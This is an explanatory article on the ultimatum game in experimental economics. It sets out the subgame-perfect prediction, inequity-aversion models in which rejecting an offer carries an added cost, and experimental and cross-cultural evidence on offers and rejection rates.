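# Costly Rejection in the Ultimatum Game: The Subgame-Perfect Prediction and the Experiments

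## The ultimatum game and the prediction that any positive offer is accepted

In the ultimatum game, which economists use to study bargaining, a proposer suggests how to split a fixed sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; if she rejects, neither gets anything. If both players care only about money, game theory predicts that the proposer will keep all or nearly all of it and the responder will accept any positive offer. In experiments, however, people often reject low offers, even though they would earn more by accepting. Economists still disagree about what these rejections refute.

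### Solving the game from the end

If a proposer must divide $10 in whole dollars, he has eleven possible offers, from $0 to $10. The responder sees the offer and can only accept or reject it, which ends the game. If he offers $3 and she accepts, he gets $7 and she gets $3. The disagreement payoffs, which the players receive after a rejection, are zero for both.

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that fixes a player's action at every point where that player might have to move. The proposer moves once, so his strategy is a single number. The responder's strategy is a list of eleven replies, one for each possible offer, and she has 2,048 such lists to choose from. Her list includes replies to offers the proposer will never make, and the whole argument about threats depends on including them.

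Suppose now that both players are money-maximising, meaning that they care only about their own payoff from the game. The standard way to solve the game is backward induction, which means working out what the player who decides last would do, and then stepping back to the decision before it.

The responder decides last. She accepts any offer from $1 to $10, because refusing would leave her with nothing. If the offer is $0, she gets nothing whether she accepts or refuses. She therefore has two optimal plans, which are to accept every offer or to accept only the positive ones.

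The proposer can foresee her replies. If she accepts every offer, his best offer is $0, which leaves him the full $10. If she refuses only $0, offering $0 earns him nothing, offering $1 earns him $9, and offering more earns him less, so he offers $1. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) find the same two solutions for any whole number of units, with the proposer keeping either everything or everything but one unit.

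These two solutions are the game's subgame-perfect equilibria in pure strategies, meaning that neither player randomises. A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some point onward. This game has twelve subgames, the full game and one following each of the eleven possible offers. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a concept Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Allowing the responder to randomise adds equilibria but no new offers. If she accepts zero with probability q, the proposer expects $10q from offering nothing and gets a certain $9 from offering $1, so he offers nothing when q is above 0.9 and $1 when it is below.

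The second equilibrium exists because money has a smallest unit. If the pie is divided in cents, the positive offer falls to one cent, as Ozdaglar (2005) notes in *Lecture 14*. If the pie is perfectly divisible, this equilibrium disappears. Osborne (2004) explains in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* that if the responder refuses zero and accepts everything above it, the proposer has no best offer, because she would also accept half of any positive offer he makes. The only remaining equilibrium is an offer of zero that she accepts. Textbooks differ on whether the prediction is "nothing" or "the smallest coin", but the difference doesn't matter for the experiments because she accepts every positive offer in both versions.

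### An even split as an equilibrium

The argument depends on subgame perfection, because Nash equilibrium, an older and weaker requirement, allows almost any outcome. In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, but only as judged from the start of the game. Suppose the proposer offers $5, and the responder plans to accept $5 or more and refuse anything less. He cannot gain by changing his offer, since a higher one costs him money and a lower one leaves him with nothing. Given his offer, no other plan brings her more than $5. An even split is therefore a Nash equilibrium outcome, and the same construction works for every other division of the pie. There is even a Nash equilibrium without a deal, in which he offers nothing and she plans to refuse everything.

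Her plan to refuse $4 keeps him offering $5, and it costs her nothing as long as he never offers $4. If he did, she would have to choose between $4 and nothing, and a money-maximising responder would take the $4. Her threat is therefore not credible, and subgame perfection excludes the equilibrium that depends on it. This assumes she is free to reconsider. If she could commit in advance to refusing anything under $5, and let the proposer know it, she would get $5.

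The prediction that any positive offer is accepted also follows from eliminating weakly dominated strategies, as Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. A strategy is weakly dominated if it never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. A plan to refuse $4 is weakly dominated because planning to accept it does just as well if the offer never comes and better if it does.

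### Two assumptions in one prediction

The prediction combines a claim about reasoning with a claim about motive. The first is that players act on their preferences at every point of the game, and that the proposer foresees that the responder will. The second is that both players want only money. The definition of subgame perfection takes the players' preferences as given and does not mention money, so an analyst who writes dollar amounts at the end of each branch has added the second claim.

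Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, takes the prediction apart with a small version of the game, in which the proposer can offer only an even split, which stands automatically, or 10 per cent, which the responder may refuse. To predict that he offers 10 per cent and she accepts, one needs five hypotheses:

- she prefers 10 per cent to nothing for both;
- she acts on that preference;
- he knows these two things, or thinks them likely enough;
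- he prefers 90 per cent to half;
- he acts on what he knows and wants.

A rejection shows that at least one of the first two assumptions is false, but not which one. Suppose the responder likes the even split best, both getting nothing second, and a 10 per cent share least. Then rejecting the 10 per cent offer is her best reply, and if the proposer knows her preferences and would rather have half than nothing, subgame perfection predicts an even split. On Weibull's view, early experimenters saw even splits and announced that subgame perfection had failed, but they had shown only that the assumptions were not all true.

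Osborne considers a player who values a division at the money received minus β times the gap between the two shares, a simple form of inequity aversion (a dislike of earning less, or more, than the other player). If β is one half for the responder, an offer of $2 from the $10 pie is worth 2 − ½ × 6 = −1 to her, so she prefers to reject it and get nothing. An offer of $3 is worth 3 − ½ × 4 = 1, so she accepts. A proposer who knows this and wants only money will use backward induction and offer $3.

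But in that equilibrium nobody rejects anything, because the proposer knows the smallest offer the responder will accept and offers at least that much. Osborne notes that to explain actual rejections, one must also assume that responders differ and that the proposer does not know which type he faces. This is a modest addition. A more serious worry is that a preference can always be found to fit a choice already made. If refusing $1 is itself the proof that the responder preferred getting nothing to getting $1, then no rejection could count against her rationality. Osborne's answer is to require that the same preferences account for behaviour in related games. Weibull would have experimenters ask subjects, separately from the play, how they rank the possible outcomes.

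The claim about reasoning could also be false. People mostly deal with others they will meet again, so they benefit from a reputation for refusing small shares. Osborne suggests that subjects may apply this rule of thumb in the laboratory without thinking through a game that is played only once. A responder who does this may reject an offer even if they care only about money.

Andreoni and Blanchard (2002), in *Testing Subgame Perfection Apart From Fairness in Ultimatum Games*, tried to measure the effects of fairness and imperfect learning separately. Over ten rounds, responders stated the lowest offer they would take from a pie of 100 chips. Some were paid according to their winnings. Others were paid only according to how their winnings ranked against those of fellow responders, so a selfish proposer no longer gained at their expense and rejecting an offer could only lower their rank.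 By the last round, the average minimum was about 10 chips for responders paid by rank and about 20 for the others. Andreoni and Blanchard attributed roughly half of the departure from the subgame-perfect prediction to fairness and the rest to imperfect learning. However, the share attributed to learning is a residual, so it contains whatever the ranking failed to remove, including any confusion about the ranking itself.

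High offers are weaker evidence than rejections on both counts. A proposer who gives away $5 may be generous, or he may want only money and fear a refusal. The responder moves last, so he doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. Güth and Kocher also find the frequent even offers less of a problem for game theory than the rejections, but for a different reason, which is that every division of the pie, including an even one, is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. They conclude that the rejections are evidence against the assumption that people always maximise their own payoff, but not against rationality in a broader sense.

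### How experimenters record a rejection

The usual design tries to remove ordinary reasons for refusing an offer. Players are anonymous and play each other only once, so a responder cannot build a reputation with the proposer or expect better treatment next time. When subjects play several rounds, experimenters commonly give them a new partner each time. Experimenters also pay subjects real money according to the outcome, because refusing an offer on a questionnaire costs nothing.

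Experimenters collect the responder's decision in two main ways. Under direct response, she sees the actual offer and accepts or rejects it. Under the strategy method, she states her reply to every possible offer before she learns the actual one, and the experimenter carries out the reply that applies. A shorter variant asks only for her minimum acceptable offer. This assumes that anyone who accepts $3 would also accept $4, which holds for most people, although Güth and Kocher report a few who refuse offers of more than half the money.

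The strategy method is attractive because it provides more data on low offers. If hardly any proposer offers $1, direct response yields hardly any replies to $1, and those replies matter most here. The method should not change what money-maximising players accept, but it slightly changes the theory. A responder who commits herself before seeing the offer has no subgame of her own, so subgame perfection no longer excludes the threat behind the even split, and the prediction has to rest on weak dominance instead.

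It is less settled whether people respond differently under the two methods. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, collected 29 comparisons across many kinds of game. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine had mixed results. The evidence for the ultimatum game is more worrying. Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, randomly assigned online responders to one method or the other in a game over 50 cents, and found acceptance about 20 percentage points lower under the strategy method. In a laboratory experiment over one euro, the gap was 18 points at a given offer, and it made little difference whether responders answered for every possible offer or named the minimum they would accept. Chen and Schonger argue that the two methods are equivalent only in terms of money. If what a responder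 would do about an insulting offer affects how she feels about a decent one, having to answer both at once may change her answers.

Yet an earlier experiment by Oxoby and McLeish, which Brandts and Charness describe, found the opposite for low offers. Responders accepted an actual offer of 3 out of 10 slightly more than a tenth of the time, compared with half the time under the strategy method. Because the results disagree in sign, they don't support a general correction. A rejection rate from one method is a poor benchmark for a rate from the other, so it is safer to compare rates within a single experiment that uses one method.

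### What a rejection costs

The cost of rejecting an offer is the responder's payoff from accepting minus her payoff from rejecting. In the classic game, this equals the offer she forgoes. An experimenter can increase it by imposing a further loss on her if she rejects.

Rejection also takes money from the proposer, and the price of punishment is what the responder gives up for each unit she takes from him. With a pie of 1 and an offer of x, she loses x and he loses 1 − x, so the price is x/(1 − x). For the $10 pie:

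| Offer | Responder gives up | Proposer loses | Price of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $1 | $9 | 0.11 |
| 20 per cent | $2 | $8 | 0.25 |
| 40 per cent | $4 | $6 | 0.67 |

At an even split, the price of rejection reaches 1, meaning the responder gives up one dollar for each dollar the proposer loses. Güth and Kocher use the inverse of this ratio as a measure of the efficiency of punishment. At an offer of 10 per cent, the proposer loses nine dollars for each dollar the responder gives up.

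The cost of refusing an offer is the money the responder gives up, and the price of punishment is that cost for each dollar the proposer loses. If the pie rises from $10 to $1,000, refusing a 10 per cent offer costs $100 instead of $1, but the price stays at $0.11. A money-maximising responder ignores the price, because the proposer's losses are worth nothing to her, and she needs to know only whether the cost is above zero. For a responder who cares about the proposer's share, both may matter. In the classic game with a fixed pie, both rise with the offer, and so does the fairness of the split, up to one half. If a responder refuses $1 and accepts $4, those two choices therefore don't show whether she thinks $4 is a decent share or finds 67 cents too much to pay for each dollar the proposer would lose.

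## How a cost of rejecting changes the equilibrium

An experimenter can separate the fairness of an offer from the cost of rejecting it by keeping the offer fixed and changing what the players receive after a rejection. Those payoffs are then no longer zero, so the equilibrium may change too.

### Disagreement payoffs other than zero

Suppose the pie is still $10, divided in whole dollars, but a rejection leaves the proposer with $2 and the responder with $3. A money-maximising responder then accepts $4 or more, refuses $2 or less, and is indifferent at $3. The proposer offers $3 if he can count on her to accept it and $4 if he can't. Either way, he earns more than the $2 he would get from a rejection.

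The proposer and the responder divide a pie of 1. If the responder rejects the offer, the proposer gets a disagreement payoff of dP and she gets one of dR, so she accepts any offer above dR. If the pie is perfectly divisible, the proposer offers dR in equilibrium and she accepts, as Kohnz (2006) notes in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*. The classic prediction is the case where dR is zero. If money has a smallest unit, an offer one unit above dR can also be an equilibrium, for the same reason as in the classic game. Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2017) therefore counted both offers as equilibrium play in *Asymmetric outside options in ultimatum bargaining*, where they varied the two disagreement payoffs in the laboratory.

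The proposer's own disagreement payoff affects whether he wants a deal but not how much he offers. He wants a deal as long as dP and dR add up to less than the pie. If his payoff after a rejection rose from $2 to $5, he would still offer $3 or $4, and the responder would still accept.

### A loss for refusing

Now suppose that refusing costs the responder an added $1 on top of the offer she forgoes, so that her disagreement payoff is −$1.

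In the classic game, the responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting $0, which allows a second equilibrium. When rejecting costs $1, she gets $0 if she accepts that offer and loses $1 if she rejects it. She now strictly prefers to accept each of the eleven possible offers, so the proposer offers $0. Because she is never indifferent, this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if the players can randomise.

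For money-maximising players, an added cost of rejecting, whether one cent or $100, lowers the predicted offer by at most one coin and leaves the predicted rejection rate at zero. The prediction is the same whether or not a rejection also imposes an added cost on the proposer.

The size of the added cost, c, would matter if the proposer could make a negative offer, demanding a payment from the responder. If refusing costs her $3, she would rather pay $2 than refuse, and she is indifferent between paying $3 and refusing. With perfectly divisible money, he demands exactly c and she pays it, so he gets the whole pie plus c. The usual rules prevent this by limiting offers to between zero and the whole pie. The result also depends on the loss being automatic. If the proposer had to impose it himself, at some expense, he would have no reason to do so once she had refused, so his threat would be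 no more credible than her threat to refuse $4.

### Why an even split survives

An added cost changes the Nash equilibria much less. The responder can still hold the proposer to an even split by planning to refuse anything under $5. Refusing $4 would now cost her $5 instead of $4, but he never offers $4, so her threat costs her nothing, however large c is. The same is true for any other division of the pie.

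The Nash equilibrium without a deal does disappear, because in it the responder actually rejects an offer of nothing. Once rejecting costs a dollar, she does better by accepting that offer.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, studied which of the many Nash equilibria a population might reach by trial and error. A responder who would refuse an offer of 10 per cent loses money only when she receives one. If proposers rarely make such offers, she has little opportunity to learn that refusing is a mistake.

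An added cost increases what a responder loses each time she rejects a low offer, but it doesn't make low offers more common. If one proposer in a hundred offers $1, a responder who plans to reject that offer loses one cent per game on average. An added cost of $1 raises the average loss to two cents. A responder who wants only money but learns slowly could therefore keep threatening to reject low offers for a long time, even though subgame perfection rules out that threat for every c.

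### A responder who dislikes being behind

The prediction changes more if the responder also cares about what the proposer gets. The standard model of inequity aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. It differs from Osborne's simpler version in using separate weights for being behind and being ahead. For two players, a player's utility is

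own payoff − α × (amount by which he or she is behind) − β × (amount by which he or she is ahead).

At most one of the two amounts is positive. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero but less than 1, and that α is at least as large as β. A player with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce his lead by a dollar, which they consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α.

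If the responder is offered a share x of at least one half, accepting puts her level or ahead and gives her a utility of x − β(2x − 1). This is positive because β is below 1, and refusing would give her zero, so she accepts. If x is below one half, accepting leaves her behind by 1 − 2x, and its utility is x − α(1 − 2x). She accepts if this is at least zero, which means that

x ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

This is her minimum acceptable offer. It is 20 per cent of the pie if α is one third and 30 per cent if α is three quarters. As α grows, it approaches one half but never reaches it.

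People in some societies do refuse offers of half or more. In *Homo Æqualis*, Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009) ran the ultimatum game and two related games in 15 societies, from American students to hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. In several of these societies, the pattern of rejection was U-shaped, with people refusing both low and high offers. Most of the predictions the researchers derived by combining inequality aversion with subgame perfection still held. They suspected that a taste for vengeance explained some of the exceptions.

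The responder's minimum acceptable offer depends on α alone. It's a little misleading to call her refusal a preference for fairness, because she may have a β of zero, which means she wouldn't mind being ahead. While the proposer is ahead, every extra dollar he gets lowers her utility by α. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, call this spite. Their model adds a moral concern, under which people also give weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. They show that a responder refuses some positive offers if and only if she has some spite, though moral concern can raise a spiteful responder's minimum.

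### The minimum acceptable offer with an added cost

Suppose first that a rejection costs both players c. They both end up at −c, so neither is behind, and the responder's utility from refusing is simply −c. She accepts a share x below one half if x − α(1 − 2x) ≥ −c, which gives a minimum of

(α − c)/(1 + 2α).

If only the responder loses c, she ends up at −c and the proposer at zero. She has lost the money and is also behind by c, so her utility from refusing is −c − αc. Her minimum is then

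(α − c(1 + α))/(1 + 2α).

If either formula gives a negative number, she accepts every offer.

Both are special cases of a formula that Kohnz derives for any pair of disagreement payoffs: [α + dR − α max(dP − dR, 0) − β max(dR − dP, 0)] / (1 + 2α). Kohnz considers only disagreement payoffs of zero or more, but the algebra is the same for losses. Unlike in the money-maximising case, the proposer's disagreement payoff matters, because it affects the gap between the players' payoffs after a rejection.

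When the pie is $10, a responder whose α is 1 rejects any offer below $3.33 in the classic game. Adding a rejection cost of $1, so that c is 0.1 of the pie, lowers her minimum to $3.00 if both players pay it and to $2.67 if only she does. At $2.67 she gets $4.66 less than the proposer, so her utility from accepting is about −2. Rejecting also gives her −2, because she loses $1 and ends up $1 behind the proposer.

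As her own loss from rejecting grows, her minimum keeps falling, and it reaches zero when c is $5. If the proposer keeps the whole $10 and she accepts, her utility is −10. If she rejects, she loses $5 and ends up $5 behind the proposer, so her utility is also −10. With any larger loss, she strictly prefers accepting an offer of $0 to rejecting it, so she never rejects. If both players bear the loss, her minimum doesn't reach zero until c is $10.

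Responders differ, of course. To match the results of earlier ultimatum experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed four values of α and a share of the population for each. With a $10 pie, these values imply the following minimum acceptable offers:

| α | Share of responders | Classic game | Both lose $1 | Only the responder loses $1 | Responder's loss at which rejection ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
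| 0 | 30 per cent | $0 | $0 | $0 | none needed |
| 0.5 | 30 per cent | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.75 | $3.33 |
| 1 | 30 per cent | $3.33 | $3.00 | $2.67 | $5.00 |
| 4 | 10 per cent | $4.44 | $4.33 | $3.89 | $8.00 |

In this population, 70 per cent of responders refuse an offer of $2 in the classic game. If refusing costs an extra $1, 40 per cent refuse. At an extra $3, only 10 per cent do, and at $5 nobody does. The refusal rate falls in large steps because there are only four types. It would decline more smoothly in a population with many different values of α.

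An even split may no longer be the obvious standard of fairness when a rejection hurts one player more than the other. Kohnz considers an alternative in which the players first receive their disagreement payoffs and then split the rest equally. If a rejection costs the responder $1 and the proposer nothing, this standard gives her $4.50 of the $10 pie. Her minimum acceptable offer is still $2.67, because she is less bothered by a low offer but also less bothered by being a dollar behind after a rejection, and the two changes cancel out.

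The evidence for such exact figures is mixed. In *Inequality Aversion in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Conflict Payoffs*, Fischer (2005) tested minimum acceptable offers derived in this way and found that they were mostly good predictions, though responders favoured by a rejection were more selfish than the model could explain. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues found that the equilibria for both inequity-averse and selfish players had little predictive power.

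The values of α are another source of doubt. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, had the same people play four games and found that inequity aversion predicted aggregate behaviour better than individual behaviour. A responder's α in the classic game may therefore be a poor guide to what she will do when refusing costs more, which makes the model's prediction of the direction of the change more reliable than its prediction of the amount in cents.

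### The price of punishment with an added cost

When only the responder bears the added cost, she gives up x + c by refusing and the proposer loses 1 − x. The price of punishment rises from x/(1 − x) to

(x + c)/(1 − x).

For an offer of $2 from a $10 pie, the price of rejection, meaning what the responder gives up per dollar the proposer loses, is 0.25 in the classic game. It rises to 0.375 with an added cost of $1 and 0.875 with an added cost of $5. An added cost also puts a price on refusing an offer of nothing, which is free in the classic game. If the proposer loses c as well, the price is (x + c)/(1 − x + c), where x and c are fractions of the pie. With a loss of $1 each, the responder gives up $3 to take $9 from the proposer, at a price of 0.33. This is lower than when only she bears the $1 cost, but still higher than in the classic game.

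Fehr and Schmidt point out that a player who is behind will give up one dollar if doing so takes (1 + α)/α dollars from the other player. The most she will pay to take one dollar from the other player is therefore α/(1 + α) dollars, which is $0.50 if α is 1 and $0.80 if α is 4. An inequity-averse responder who is offered less than half refuses when the price of punishment is below this limit and accepts when it is above. Setting the price equal to the limit and solving for x gives the minimum acceptable offer in each of the three cases. With an α of 1 and an added cost of $5, punishing even an offer of nothing costs $0.50 per dollar taken, which is her limit, so she stops refusing at that point.

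Because the price is a ratio, an experimenter can also change the cost of rejecting without changing the price. If a rejection reduces both players' shares by the same proportion instead of to zero, both lose less, but the price stays at x/(1 − x). In the impunity game, the proposer loses nothing when the responder rejects, so the responder cannot punish the proposer by rejecting, and an inequity-averse responder accepts every positive offer.

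### Three predictions about rejection

If responders want only money and play the subgame-perfect equilibrium, raising the added cost of rejection doesn't change how often they reject a given low offer, because they already accept every positive offer. Inequity-averse responders who differ in α reject such an offer less often as the cost rises, until they accept everything.

The third possibility is that responders refuse low offers whatever it costs them. A responder might follow a rule against taking less than 30 per cent, or she might simply be angry. In the model of Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), a responder's frustration depends on how far the payoff from accepting falls short of what she expected, and an added cost of refusing does not change that payoff. But anger doesn't always make cost irrelevant, because she may still decide that acting on it is too expensive. In *Do Non-strategic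 Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman (2003) studied a game in which group members pay to punish each other after contributing to a common project. They asked whether people ignore the cost of punishing or buy less punishment when it becomes more expensive, as they do with ordinary goods.

People already refuse positive offers in the classic game, which is evidence against the first prediction even without an added cost. Its defenders can reply that refusing $1 costs too little to matter, and that rejections will vanish once they become expensive. Inequity aversion also predicts that rejections vanish at a high enough cost, so the two accounts differ most at moderate costs, where many inequity-averse responders should still refuse.

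To test these predictions, an experimenter has to compare how often responders reject the same offer, or compare their minimum acceptable offers, because the overall rejection rate can stay the same even when the cost has an effect. For example, if a proposer wants only money and faces the four types of responder in the table, he earns most on average in the classic game by offering $3.33, which 10 per cent of responders refuse. If refusing costs the responder, but not the proposer, an extra $1, the proposer's best offer falls to $2.67, which 10 per cent also refuse. The overall rejection rate is unchanged, although every responder who had a positive minimum acceptable offer has lowered that minimum.

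Even a decline in rejections of the same offer would not show that responders are inequity-averse, because they might be rejecting by mistake and make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. Gale and colleagues explore this idea with a learning model in which the amount of error depends on what an error would cost. An experimenter can tell the two explanations apart by changing who bears the loss. If rejections are mistakes of this kind, only the responder's own loss should matter, so an added cost of $1 should have the same effect whether or not the proposer also loses $1. An inequity-averse responder with an α of 1 lowers her minimum acceptable offer by 67 cents if she alone loses the dollar, but by only 33 cents if the proposer loses one too.

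## The first experiment in Cologne and the results that followed

In September 1977, his first month as a professor of economics in Cologne, Werner Güth obtained 1,000 German marks to run experiments. The funding came through a workshop where Wulf Albers and Günther Bamberg were trying to interest game theorists and social psychologists in experimental work. Güth used the money for a study of auctions and the first experiment on the ultimatum game.

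Güth and Kocher recall that subjects in many bargaining experiments of the time sat face to face and talked freely, so a deal could depend on someone's looks or on whether the subjects already knew each other. Güth wanted to exclude such influences. He also knew of studies in which people often divided a reward fairly with someone else, and he wondered whether they would still do so if the other person could respond.

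### Twenty-one pairs

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the Cologne experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Twenty-one proposers each offered one of 21 responders a share of a pie of 4 to 10 marks. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) report in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* that the average offer was 36.7 per cent of the pie and that two of the 21 responders (9.5 per cent) rejected their offers. One responder refused 1.20 marks from a pie of 4, which cost the proposer 2.80.

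According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, seven of the proposers offered exactly half, which was the most common offer. The other 14 must then have offered about 30 per cent on average.

A week later the same people played again. By Falk's count, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, only two proposers offered half, and five responders rejected their offers. The 19 uneven offers again averaged about 30 per cent, so the overall average fell because fewer proposers offered an even split. Offers were now closer to the subgame-perfect prediction, but more responders departed from it by rejecting.

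With so few games, the rise from two rejections to five could easily be chance. The first figure alone is compatible with a true rejection rate from about 1 to 30 per cent. Cooper and Dutcher (2011) did later find a change in the same direction, reporting in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* that responders reject low offers more often as they gain experience.

### Pooled offers and rejections

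Other experimenters soon repeated the game, and the Cologne averages were fairly typical. Oosterbeek and colleagues gathered 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries, keeping only standard games played for real money. The median pie was $10. Proposers offered 40.4 per cent on average, and the averages for single experiments ranged from 26 to 58 per cent. Oosterbeek and colleagues could also calculate a rejection rate for 66 of the results, which averaged 16.2 per cent and ranged from zero to 40 per cent, so experiments differ more in how often responders reject than in what proposers offer.

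*Social preferences across different populations* (Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2021) pooled 96 results from the ultimatum game. An earlier conference version of the paper reports an average offer of 42.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 40.9 to 44.3). The two estimates are close, but they draw partly on the same experiments, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher in experiments that used the strategy method, after allowing for the size of the offer and the pie. Chen and Schonger's randomised comparisons showed a difference in the same direction. A pooled rate of 16 per cent therefore combines results from two procedures that probably produce different rates, although most of the results come from direct response.

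The most recent survey, *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (Chowdhury, Rangaswamy and Kolte, 2026), reviewed 31 empirical studies of what influences responders, from mood and personality to social norms and the payoffs available elsewhere. It calls accepting fair offers and rejecting unfair ones "typical", accepting unfair offers "generous", and rejecting fair ones "miserly". Many of the findings in its tables concern people who accept unfair offers, and only two concern people who reject fair ones. The tables show the direction of each influence, so they are more useful for explaining departures from the average than for estimating it.

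### Rejection rates by size of offer

An overall rejection rate depends heavily on what proposers offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that when an experiment's average offer was one percentage point higher, its rejection rate was about half a point lower. But they had only one average offer per experiment, and an average of 40 per cent can combine many even splits, which responders accept, with a few very low offers, which they refuse. The comparison may therefore greatly understate how sharply individual responders react to the size of an offer.

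According to Güth and Kocher, responders in experiments almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. They accept smaller offers less often, and the acceptance rate quickly approaches zero for offers below 20 per cent.

A class in advanced economic theory provides a small example with exact counts, in the University of Toronto's *Results of experiment on Ultimatum Game* (2008). Half of the students wrote down an offer from a pie of $5, and the other half accepted or rejected it:

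| Offer, as a share of $5 | Number of offers | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 per cent | 9 | 8 |
| 10 per cent | 2 | 1 |
| 20 per cent | 6 | 3 |
| 30 to 35 per cent | 2 | 0 |
| 40 per cent | 3 | 0 |
| 50 to 60 per cent | 3 | 0 |

Seven students offered exactly one cent, the textbook prediction, and six of the responders refused. The class rejected 12 of 25 offers, three times the pooled rate, because so many were tiny. Refusing also cost unusually little because the instructor paid only one pair, chosen at random. A responder who turned down $1 therefore gave up four cents on average.

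### Why a proposer who wants only money may offer 40 per cent

A money-maximising proposer who expects some responders to refuse low offers must weigh how much he would keep against the chance that the responder accepts. Suppose the pie is $10 and responders accept at the rates in the third column below. These rates are invented, but they follow the pattern Güth and Kocher describe.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Average earnings | Chance needed to match an offer of $4 |
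|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9 | 10 per cent | $0.90 | 63 per cent |
| $2 | $8 | 40 per cent | $3.20 | 71 per cent |
| $3 | $7 | 70 per cent | $4.90 | 81 per cent |
| $4 | $6 | 95 per cent | $5.70 | – |
| $5 | $5 | 100 per cent | $5.00 | impossible |

The proposer earns the most on average by offering $4. If he offers $3 instead, he gains a dollar when the responder accepts, but he loses $6 when she refuses and would have accepted $4. Offering $5 gives up a dollar to avoid a refusal that was already unlikely at $4.

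The average earnings in the last column depend heavily on the exact acceptance rates. If 85 per cent of responders accepted $3, that would be the better offer, with average earnings of $5.95. In the Toronto class, the two students who offered 30 and 35 per cent did better than those who offered 40, but two offers are very weak evidence. Güth and Kocher report that, at the rejection rates observed in experiments, the most profitable offer is either an even split or about 40 per cent. The average proposer therefore offers roughly what a selfish person who knew these rates would offer.

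A real proposer doesn't know these rates. If he dislikes risk, he has another reason to offer more, because an even split comes closest to guaranteeing him a payment.

### Taking away the right to refuse

The same offer of $4 could also come from someone who wants to share. The dictator game separates the two motives by removing the responder's decision. One player divides the money, and the other has to accept the division. A money-maximising dictator gives nothing, and fear of rejection can't explain any amount that a dictator does give.

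Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton compared the ultimatum and dictator games in 1994 and found that proposers offered significantly more than dictators gave. Cochard and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, using 144 dictator-game results. In the conference version, the estimated average gift is 30.6 per cent of the pie, compared with 42.6 per cent in the ultimatum game. On these figures, fear of rejection accounts for about 12 percentage points of the average offer, and proposers would give the other 30 or so anyway.

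That division is only approximate. The simple average in the dictator experiments is 25.3 per cent, and the higher figure includes a correction because the published results appear to be a skewed sample. Without the correction, the gap between the games is about 16 points. The gap also varies between countries. In the conference version's main estimates, it is about 6 points at the lowest level of economic development in the sample and 18 at the highest. However, most laboratory experiments took place in richer countries, and experiments in poorer countries were more often in the field, so it is hard to separate the effect of development from the effect of the setting.

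Dictators might also give because an experimenter is watching. About half of the dictator results came from experiments with a double-blind procedure, designed so that even the experimenters could not link a decision to a person. Dictators did not give significantly less in those experiments, which makes this explanation less likely.

Barr and colleagues could see which individual proposers respond to the threat of rejection, because in nearly all the societies they studied the same people divided money first as dictators and then as proposers. Those who gave nothing or 10 per cent as dictators offered substantially more in the ultimatum game, while those who gave at least 20 per cent did not offer significantly more. The threat of rejection therefore seems mainly to raise offers from people who would otherwise keep nearly everything. Since the two decisions came one after the other, some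 proposers may have repeated their first choice out of habit, in which case the comparison understates the effect of the threat.

The standard prediction is therefore wrong about what both proposers and responders want, but the error is clearer for responders. Fear of rejection can lead a proposer who cares only about money to make a generous offer, but it can't explain why a responder would turn money down.

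### Fifteen societies

Most of this evidence comes from students in rich countries. Comparing countries is also difficult when each experiment takes place in a single city. Oosterbeek and colleagues point out that one team found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, while another found the reverse. When they grouped the 75 results by region, offers did not differ significantly, but rejection rates did. Compared with responders in the eastern United States, those in Asia rejected offers more often and those in the western United States less often.

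In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues published results from 15 small-scale societies, where offers varied more than in any earlier research. Critics objected that the procedure had differed from place to place, and rejections were too rare to show much about responders. Several of the researchers then ran new experiments with a stricter design. They set the pie close to a day's local wage, restricted offers to steps of 10 per cent, and used the strategy method. Barr and colleagues analysed these new data, which cover a partly different set of 15 societies.

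To measure rejection, they matched every proposer's offer with every responder's plan in the same society, instead of using only the randomly assigned pairs. Overall, 14 per cent of these pairings ended in rejection, ranging from 0.3 per cent among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, to 51 per cent among the Maragoli, subsistence farmers in Kenya. The table gives averages for six of the societies, as percentages of the pie.

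| Society | Gift as dictator | Ultimatum offer | Minimum acceptable offer | Pairings ending in rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 26 | 27 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 26 | 26 | 25 | 35 |
| Emory University students, US | 32 | 41 | 21 | 12 |
| Gusii, Kenya | 33 | 40 | 38 | 15 |
| Maragoli, Kenya | 35 | 25 | 30 | 51 |
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | 41 | 51 | 37 | 41 |
| All 15 societies | 37 | 39 | 18 | 14 |

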